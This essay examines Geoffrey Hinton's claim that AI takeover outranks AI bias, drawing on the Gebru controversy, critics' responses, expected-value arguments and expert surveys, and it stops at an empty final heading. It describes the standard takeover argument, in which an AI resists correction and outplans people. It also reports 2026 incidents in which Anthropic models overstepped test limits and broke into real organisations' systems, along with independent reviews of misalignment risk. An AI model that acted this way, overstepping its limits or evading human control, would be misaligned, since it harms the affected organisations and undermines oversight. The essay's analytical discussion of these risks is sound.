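# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI takeover is a more serious threat than AI bias and discrimination

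## What Hinton said about Gebru's concerns, and how his critics answered

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his decades of work on artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. In May 2023, just after leaving Google himself, Hinton said on CNN that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Three months later he said explicitly that AI surpassing and replacing humans is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. People have argued about this ever since, often debating at once which harm would be worse, which should get the next effort, and whether talking about one draws attention away from the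 other.

The remark touched on a divide between two research communities. People in AI ethics study the fairness and accountability of systems already in use, such as face recognition that misidentifies some groups more often than others. People in AI safety worry about loss of control and catastrophe, mostly from systems more capable than today's. Their central term, existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world where people survive but can't regain control from AI systems.

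Some researchers worry about both AI takeover and bias. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had warned for years about biased data sets. The day after the CNN interview, he said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

### Gebru's warning and her exit from Google

Gebru grew up in Ethiopia and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. Before joining Google, she worked with Joy Buolamwini on a study of commercial face-classification software, which misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and of light-skinned men 0.8% of the time. At Google she co-led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title mocks large language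 models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, by comparing them to parrots that repeat language without understanding it.

Much of the argument is about where a model's training text comes from. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), a reprint of a feature from the American edition, reports that women and girls made up less than 15% of Wikipedia's contributors, and men 67% of Reddit's users. A model that learns from such sources picks up and reproduces their prejudices. When another group of researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "the man worked as", it continued with a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart. For "the woman worked as" it produced a prostitute, and for "the Black man worked as", a pimp. Filtering out offensive words creates another problem, because it also removes text in which gay people,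 for example, use a former slur for themselves. Gebru also worried about the environmental impact of all that computing, but none of these concerns was about machines taking over.

Gebru and Google still disagree about how she left, and she says Google fired her. Twelve days after her departure, she told MIT Technology Review that a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, had ordered her team to retract the paper shortly before Thanksgiving. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to the criticisms she had managed to gather. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google made some changes, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would consider resigning. She also emailed women colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized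 voices". Her employment ended the next day, 2 December 2020.

Google says Gebru resigned. By her own account she had raised the possibility of leaving, so Google's version has some basis. But she learned from her own staff that she no longer had a job, which would be unusual if she had resigned. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, granted that the paper "surveyed valid concerns about LLMs" but complained that it "ignored too much relevant research". In 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her exit. By mid-December 2020 more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her dismissal. Hinton, then a vice president and engineering fellow at the company, made no public comment.

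### The CNN exchange

Jake Tapper asked Hinton about that silence on 2 May 2023. According to the rush transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023), Tapper first asked how AI could kill humans. Hinton answered that something much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them and could program its way around restrictions, and said he had no solution. Tapper then brought up the whistleblowers who had warned about AI before, named Gebru (referring to her as "his", which Hinton corrected), and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind them more.

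Hinton replied briefly that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his. He thought people find it easier to speak up once they've left their employer, and he said the whistleblowers' concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as AI outsmarting people and taking over. Tapper moved straight on to a clip of Steve Wozniak, so Hinton didn't have to explain his answer.

Hinton mentioned neither bias nor extinction in that answer, so anyone who remembers him saying that extinction matters more than racism has added both terms. He was asked whether he had let his colleagues down, and he didn't say yes or no. He compared the subject matter instead, which made it sound as though he had kept quiet because the stakes of Gebru's work were smaller. He may not have meant that, but it's easy to see why people heard it.

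The rest of the interview clarifies what he meant by "existential". He told Tapper that if AI takes over, "we're all in the same boat", as with nuclear war, so he thought America and China might agree to prevent it. A week later, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he defined the existential threat as the chance that AI gets more intelligent than people and takes control. He called the other threats "also severe", and named job losses that widen inequality and fakes that make it impossible to know what's true. He also wanted spending on AI to be "more like 50-50", with half for development and half for the dangers, including bad side effects as well as loss of control. So in May 2023, at least, he wasn't asking anyone to move money from work on present harms to work on takeover.

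More than 350 people, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a much blunter statement published on 30 May. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention discrimination. In *Global* (2023), a response to the statement, Amnesty International saw a "brutal double irony" in it, since some of the signatories ran the companies building the technology and had the power to make it safe.

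Hinton explicitly ranked the two threats in August, when Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by what he'd said on CNN. He said he did, and that the possibility of digital intelligence becoming much smarter than people and replacing them as "the apex intelligence" is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and ...". He added that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

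This statement is more careful than the CNN version. Hinton ranked the possibility of replacement, which needn't mean that everybody dies, above discrimination, which he accepted as already real. He didn't tell anyone to leave discrimination for later or say how to divide effort between the two, so a person could agree with him completely and still spend the next year working on wrongful arrests.

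He also said he decided not to comment on Gebru's dismissal in 2020 because he'd had no dealings with her at Google and because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it.

### The complaint about his conduct

Meredith Whittaker organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and left the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to go. By 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he hadn't shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others took real risks much earlier in their careers.

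Whittaker argued that warnings only work if the people who give them are safe, so a senior person who says nothing while the company retaliates is "tacitly endorsing" the retaliation. She granted that it may be easier to speak after leaving ("If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong"), but she didn't think speaking out then was more effective. Mitchell, who also lost her job at Google after Gebru's exit, was upset for much the same reason. She told the Associated Press that Hinton had spent a decade in a position of power there and hadn't spoken out.

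Hinton confirms the central fact, so nobody disputes it. His reason is a decent one for not taking Gebru's side on what exactly had happened that week, but a weaker one for saying nothing about how a company should treat its researchers' papers. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, from 2024, he said he became acutely aware of the existential threat only at the beginning of 2023. That explains why he hadn't warned about takeover earlier, but it does little to excuse his silence about Gebru. Her concerns were about models Google already had, and he didn't need to believe in superintelligence to defend her right to publish them. He also told PBS, a week after the CNN interview, that Google had behaved responsibly.

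If Whittaker and Mitchell are completely right, Hinton was a poor colleague, but we could conclude nothing from that about whether AI takeover is a bigger threat than discrimination. He could have marched with Whittaker against Project Maven, resigned over Gebru, and still been wrong about the ranking. His conduct does bear on how far to trust his judgment of what matters, which is probably why his critics keep making the two complaints together.

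### The complaint about the ranking

Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone would call the harms now happening to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers less than existential. She heard Hinton's ranking as a rich man saying "Those aren't existential to me."

On 8 May, Gebru and fifteen others, who described themselves as women and non-binary people of the global majority, responded directly to the CNN remark in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They rejected the premise that "only wealthy white men get to decide" what counts as an existential threat to society. They wrote that the present risks are existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism built into border systems, and for people whom biased software cuts off from vital financial services.

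Much of this dispute is over the word "existential". Hinton uses it for a threat to everyone at once, while the signatories use it for a threat that can wreck or end the lives of particular people, whatever happens to the rest of humanity. A refugee sent back to be killed loses everything, even though eight billion other people don't. The two uses are compatible, so the signatories are objecting to measuring seriousness by how many people a threat covers more than they are contradicting Hinton's claim. They also wanted a say in choosing the measure, which is fair even if Hinton's turns out to be sensible.

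Mitchell said it's "a privilege" that Hinton gets to jump past the spread of discrimination and hate language to "worry about something farther off". Rumman Chowdhury, who spoke up for Gebru in 2020 and later led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told Rolling Stone that the people she called Doomers tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so their biggest problems are things like AI setting off a nuclear weapon. She may be right, and that would explain why such people rank the threats as Hinton does, but it wouldn't settle whether the ranking is correct.

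Her other point applies more directly to Hinton. She objected to the idea that only the people who built the technology have the skill to deal with its dangers, and Hinton had said on CNN that the tech companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

Gebru went further that June at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica. According to *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023), she said that "ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake" and called it a diversion tactic by people who had put billions into AI companies. She added that Hinton had been comparing GPT-4 to a butterfly a few months earlier, "and now all of a sudden it's an existential risk", and asked why anyone was taking these people seriously.

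Hinton acknowledged on PBS that he had suddenly changed his mind after about fifty years, partly because a Google chatbot could explain why his jokes were funny. Gebru's point about tools is the more damaging one, if it's right, because AI systems with no agency of their own can't take over, and there would be no takeover threat to rank above bias. Whittaker disputed the same premise, saying that people can still unplug the servers and that there was no evidence large models have the spark of consciousness. Hinton thinks consciousness is beside the point. He told PBS that bringing sentience into it "just clouds the issue", when the question is whether these systems will get smarter than people.

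### What Hinton has said since

Hinton has continued to rank AI takeover as a more serious threat than discrimination. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he called the short-term risks of AI "very important and very urgent" and included discrimination among them. But he was "not as worried" about discrimination as other people, because he thinks it is comparatively easy to measure and reduce. Asked what he could have done differently in his career, he said he wished he had been concerned about the existential threat sooner, and he didn't mention his former colleagues.

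BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* covers his speech at the Nobel banquet a few days later. He listed echo chambers, mass surveillance, phishing, engineered viruses and autonomous weapons, and said that all of these need "urgent and forceful attention" from governments. Then he turned to the "longer term existential threat". He didn't mention discrimination. The speech was very short, so the omission doesn't prove much, but sixteen months earlier he had called for people to confront discrimination urgently.

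In a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton explained why he talks mainly about takeover. He said misuse by people accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short term risks", but he concentrates on AI "deciding it doesn't need us" because lots of people ask whether that risk is real. Addressing the public's doubts about takeover is compatible with thinking other harms deserve plenty of work. He often puts the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20%, and called the figure "just gut". A month later, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he accepted 20% within twenty years, again as a gut feeling, and complained that very little was being done about it.

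Hinton's 2026 interviews are again about loss of control. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported that after briefing senators at the Capitol in September, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. That month he also told the *Atlantic* that an AI given a harmless goal could arrive at subgoals that lead it to push people aside. In November, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he answered, "I think there is a significant chance of that."

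Hinton has changed his view of the companies. In 2023 he thought progress couldn't be stopped, declined to sign a letter asking for a six-month pause, and looked to the developers to keep AI under control. By the Nobel banquet he was saying that firms chasing short-term profits wouldn't make safety their top priority. In 2026, when OpenAI and SpaceX backed Anthropic's call to slow development of the most advanced models, he said it was better than nothing but not good enough. Whittaker had complained in 2023 that a handful of corporations would make all the decisions about AI. Hinton now wants the government to have independent evaluators test the companies' models.

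## The arguments for and against ranking takeover above discrimination

Hinton ranked takeover above discrimination in a sentence and didn't spell out his reasoning, but philosophers had written down most of the argument years earlier. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI takeover could kill everyone, or leave everyone permanently under the control of machines.
2. The chance of this isn't negligible.
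3. A threat is as serious as its probability multiplied by the harm it would do.
4. Discrimination by AI is certain, but it does so much less harm in total that even a small chance of takeover outweighs it.

The vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described the size of a risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. A stolen car is a personal risk that people can endure. Genocide is local and "terminal", meaning that the victims die or permanently lose most of their chance at the life they want. Bostrom used "existential" only for risks that are both global and terminal.

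*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out in five steps the usual case that the chance of takeover is more than negligible. People find it very hard to specify what they want an AI to do. Staying switched on and acquiring resources will help it reach whatever goal it ends up with. It may learn to improve itself until it's far more capable than people. When people notice that it's doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists. By then it can outplan them, so they can't regain control.

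### A worked example

The figures used here for extinction risk and the harm from discrimination are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction equals 82 million expected deaths, which is the average toll if many worlds like ours ran the same risk. If the harm from AI discrimination is as bad as a million deaths, takeover outranks it once the chance of extinction exceeds about 0.012%, or one in 8,200.

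If takeover left people alive but permanently subordinate, and that were half as bad as killing them, the threshold would double to about 0.024%. That is still low, which is why the argument appeals to people who think takeover is quite unlikely.

The example counts only people alive today. Bostrom also counted future people in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, extinction would prevent at least 10 million billion lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad quotes this calculation in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, at the start of a series on how such estimates have become inflated. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that it's controversial whether early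 extinction would be enormously bad, partly because philosophers disagree about whether it's a loss when possible people never come to exist.

On the illustrative numbers, the ranking holds even if only the 8.2 billion people now alive are counted. Considering living people also matters for Hinton's talk of AI "replacing" us, because Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include successors of another species. If machines with wonderful lives of their own took our place, a philosopher might hesitate to call it an existential catastrophe, but the people they replaced would still be harmed.

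The philosopher Huw Price assumes less and reaches a weaker conclusion. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned of this and argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual chance at about one in 100.

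Seven people died on the Challenger, and an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion, so Price wants a far stricter standard for AI. He suggests commercial flying's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He concludes that anyone who wants to set the takeover risk aside needs much better evidence than someone who wants to keep watching it.

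This is a good answer to people who refuse to discuss takeover, but it isn't an argument that takeover is more serious than discrimination. A hospital should monitor the risk of fire even if infections kill more of its patients. Price himself asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks from AI.

### Seriousness and priority

Even if takeover is the more serious threat, the next billion dollars may be better spent on present harms. Suppose a billion dollars of safety research would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, saving 8,200 lives in expectation. If spending the same money on present harms would avert the equivalent of 10,000 deaths, it should go there. This would be true even if takeover had a 1% chance of causing extinction, which would make it 82 times as serious as a present harm equal to a million deaths.

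Choosing which problem to work on also depends on tractability, or how much a problem shrinks for a given amount of added effort. In 2002 Bostrom treated tractability as part of seriousness, writing that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if our actions can change its probability. It's clearer to separate the two, because an asteroid that nobody can deflect would be extremely serious even though spending money on deflecting it would achieve nothing.

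Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give a real case close to the example. They list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each billion dollars would therefore cut that chance by about 2.5 in a million, saving 12,500 expected lives, slightly more than the 10,000 in the illustration. Their preferred estimate is five times higher.

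But only about $10 billion of that money would go to AI, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, so the average is weak evidence of what AI safety research achieves. The 0.1 figure is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They may be right, but a reader who finds one in 10,000 more plausible would get an estimate of 1,250 lives, and the present harms would then easily rank higher.

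The economist Charles Jones also found that the answer depends heavily on how well the spending works. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derived this formula for the best level of spending:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones put in 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, and got 1.8%. In his fuller model, the best share averages more than 8% of GDP across many combinations of assumptions, without counting future generations. But when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best share can be zero.

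Jones compares spending on AI safety with consumption in general, so his result supports consuming less to fund safety, but it doesn't support cutting bias audits in particular. Neither he nor Shulman and Thornley compared the benefit of spending another billion on AI safety with the benefit of spending it on fighting discrimination, which someone dividing a budget between the two would need to know.

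### Harms that destroy particular lives

Whittaker objected in 2023 that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. Joy Buolamwini, who had studied face-classification software with Gebru, described such harms in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an excerpt from her book *Unmasking AI*. She wrote that when she thinks of existential risk she thinks of being "excoded", her word for what happens to people whom AI systems harm. This can happen when a hospital's triage software leaves a patient without care, or when a clinical algorithm rules out an organ transplant. She concluded that "AI systems can kill us slowly." She made much the same argument when an interviewer asked her about superintelligence in Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*.

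All of this can be true and takeover can still rank above discrimination. Bostrom counts a fatal car crash as a personal terminal risk, so his scheme also covers a patient who dies because of a triage program. He wrote that a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years would be endurable for humanity, though it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. "Endurable" is a chilling word for that, and people who study persecution understandably dislike this vocabulary. But Bostrom and Buolamwini differ mainly over what to call "existential", as do Hinton and the signatories of the open letter.

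Both sides have used the word "existential" carelessly. Swoboda and colleagues criticize Buolamwini for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them, and Bengio for using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. They propose defining existential risk as the risk of extinction. That would make the term clearer, but it would exclude a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, which is a large part of what worries Hinton.

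Buolamwini does contradict Hinton when she writes that existing AI systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". A real harm has a probability of 100%, which is why the worked example counts the million deaths in full, but being real doesn't make the harm bigger. People pay for fire insurance every year, although the premium is certain and a fire is very unlikely. To overturn the ranking on these grounds, she would need to show that the chance of takeover is tiny or that present harms are much larger than people think.

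### A probability nobody can measure

Some critics think the chance of takeover is tiny, or too speculative to use in calculating expected harm. In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call a rogue superintelligence unlikely because it would have to overcome many physical limits. They would prioritize preventing the suffering we already know AI can cause.

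To reject the ranking in the worked example, though, a critic has to put the chance of extinction below one in 8,200, not just call it unlikely. If we assume for simplicity that completing all five steps of the takeover argument means extinction, someone who gives each step a one in six chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about one in 7,800, just over the threshold. Lowering the chance for each step to one in ten gives one in 100,000, well under it. Two firm sceptics could therefore disagree about the ranking.

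Critics can also question the figure of a million deaths, which is as much a guess as the 1%. If AI discrimination did harm equal to 100 million deaths, the threshold would rise to about 1.2%, and many more people could reasonably think the chance of takeover is below it. Anyone defending the ranking should therefore examine the size of present harms as carefully as the chance of takeover.

The more radical objection is that we shouldn't multiply probability by harm at all when the probability is so uncertain. Bostrom replies that a cave isn't safe if you can't tell whether there's a hungry lion inside, even if you have no statistics on lions in caves. He adds that if a careful analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably much higher, so most of the danger comes from the possibility that it's wrong.

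If a vast loss makes any probability worth acting on, a stranger can make you do anything by threatening a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price thinks the worry is reasonable but doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny. That reply works only if those estimates are at least somewhat reliable, which the critics doubt. The mugging objection is strong against Bostrom's calculations with millionths of a percentage point, but weaker against a threshold of one in 8,200, because people regularly make decisions about risks of that size.

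### Discrimination as a wrong

The argument so far equates the harm of discrimination with a million deaths, and some people will object to measuring it that way. When a tenant-screening program rejects a woman because of her race, she is wronged as well as made worse off. She has a claim against the landlord and the software company that she wouldn't have against anyone if a storm had damaged her home. The company can't cancel that claim by giving the money it saved to AI safety research.

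Bostrom acknowledges that his calculation assumes the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also says that preventing existential catastrophe isn't the only moral end, and that giving it priority is a rule of thumb for when we act out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". The rule doesn't cover a tenant suing her landlord or the judge who hears her case, because neither is acting out of that concern.

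The objection succeeds against one use of the ranking, which is to excuse a company from repairing its own product. A bank that runs a racist lending model has to fix it, even if the same money would save more expected lives elsewhere. Duties like this don't compete with good causes for funding, just as paying a debt doesn't compete with giving to charity. Hinton hasn't used the ranking to excuse companies from such repairs.

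The objection is much harder to turn into a case for ranking discrimination above takeover. People have a claim not to be killed or subjugated, and a takeover would violate it for everyone, including every victim of discrimination. A company that builds a system with a real chance of escaping control also exposes billions of people to that chance without asking them, so takeover risk can be an injustice before anything goes wrong. Greaves notes that some philosophers think early extinction might be enormously bad for reasons that don't depend on adding up welfare.

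Hardly anybody would accept letting a dangerous reactor keep running while we settle its workers' pay claims. But anyone who holds that a wrong already done to a particular person always comes before a possible wrong to billions would have to accept it.

### Whether present harms can add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) thinks the two sides have misunderstood how their concerns relate. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* cites Hinton's remark about Gebru as a notable case of treating social and existential risks as separate. She calls the familiar story, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse that people can't recover from.

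The process starts with a local disturbance, such as corrupted data or a trading error. It spreads through connected systems, much as the failure of one power station can bring down others on the grid. The effects then compound, as when one AI system builds on another's mistakes, or when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself. Eventually society reaches a tipping point, where a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

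Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Already shaky financial markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

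Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that a shock can reach the whole world, but the world recovered from it, so it's weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

A bigger problem with using the scenario to dispute Hinton's claim is that discrimination plays little part in it. Discriminatory profiling worsens inequality, but the blackout, the market crash and the wars would happen in much the same way without it. Kasirzadeh grants that not all social risks have existential implications. Later writers who adopted her distinction mostly applied it to other harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists epistemic erosion, power concentration, mass unemployment, value lock-in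 and enfeeblement as accumulative risks, but has no heading for discrimination. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to harms that build up through people's repeated conversations with AI, and treats these as distinct from existential risks.

Kasirzadeh's idea is a stronger challenge to the view of takeover as one dramatic event. Bostrom had already described "whimpers" in 2002, in which a civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites both him and Kasirzadeh in its account of existential risk from incremental AI development. If people lose control gradually, preventing it will look much more like the work AI ethics researchers already do on institutions and accountability. Kasirzadeh wants distributed monitoring of many sectors alongside central control of the most advanced systems, and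 equal attention to how social risks compound. She also points out that methods can carry over, as when research on making models interpretable for fairness led to the study of their inner workings for safety.

Accumulation could even change which work takes priority. Suppose, again for illustration, that a billion-dollar programme against discrimination also lowered the chance of a collapse that kills everyone by one in 100,000. That would save an expected 82,000 lives, ten times as many as the safety research in the earlier example. Kasirzadeh gives no such figure, and she says researchers still need new methods to work out how small risks combine.

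## What expert surveys and tests of AI systems show about the two risks

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The worked example used invented figures for extinction and discrimination. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate both kinds of risk on a common scale. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

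For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

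AI misalignment is the closest of the 24 risks on the list to the takeover Hinton warns about. It covers systems that act against human goals and might deceive people or seek power. Discrimination covers unequal treatment of people by AI, often because of race or gender.

| Chance of a catastrophe by 2030 | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Discrimination | above 5% | 5–10% |
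| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |

With pragmatic measures, all 24 risks in the study stayed above 5%, and discrimination wasn't among the five that stayed above 10%, so its figure was between 5% and 10%. Misalignment's figure was therefore at most four points higher than discrimination's, and could be slightly lower. Without new measures, neither was among the five risks with the highest average severity.

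This result is weaker evidence against Hinton's ranking than it seems, because the top level of the scale includes both a $100 billion loss and the death of everyone on Earth. One expert thought that even with pragmatic measures it would be extremely hard to keep the damage from biased AI below $20 billion a year. That would total $100 billion in five years, so discrimination could reach the top level without killing anybody. Another expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe if nothing changes.

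MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. The scale puts a million deaths on the same level as eight billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong on the same level as 100 million deaths.

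Estimates are much lower under stricter definitions. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a higher bar, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those estimates also cover only about five years, which is a short time for a takeover. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38%. That is still about thirty times the one-in-8,200 probability at which takeover became a more serious threat than discrimination in the worked example.

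The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, with 125 claiming expertise in misalignment and 100 in discrimination. People who choose to study a danger probably think it's more serious than other people do, so the table partly compares two groups of specialists who are each especially worried about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues point out this bias, and say that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is.

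The study also doesn't show which problem is easier to address. In the experts' estimates, pragmatic measures nearly halved the chance of catastrophe from misalignment. This might mean the experts think people can do a lot about it, but a risk that starts high also has further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work.

### Hinton's estimate

Hinton's latest estimate is higher than the specialists' and covers a shorter period. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that in an October 2026 interview with the Guardian he put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct in the coming decades at 10 to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained the month before that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction.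 He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September, Hinton said that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate but that nobody knows how to make one, as 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, though it's hard to see how he can rule that out if nobody knows how to estimate the chance. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it could be ten years or less.

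Other people close to the technology give similar or more alarming figures. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Huang is right that Hinton hasn't derived his estimate of the probability of AI takeover from anything, but nobody has derived an estimate close to zero either. On the expected-value argument, takeover would still be the more serious threat if its probability were 1%.

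### What AI systems did in 2026

In 2026 some AI systems did, on a small scale, things that people worried about takeover had warned of. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic concluded that they had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt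 to hide what they had done. In all these cases the testers had given the model a hacking task and switched off its usual cyber safeguards, so this is evidence of models overstepping their limits to finish a task, but only weak evidence that they would try to seize power.

Independent evaluators still thought the danger from such models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by staff at METR, a group that tests advanced AI, examines the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had access only to the company's internal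 report. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI that speeds up AI development. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In 2023 Whittaker treated takeover as a largely made-up danger and said that people could still unplug the servers. METR's reviews partly support her, since they indicate that the models of July 2026 probably couldn't cause a catastrophe. But if that is mainly because the models aren't capable enough, this finding will stop being reassuring as they improve. People also have to notice a problem before they can unplug anything. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August, after its first search had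 missed it.

### Whether bias is easy to fix

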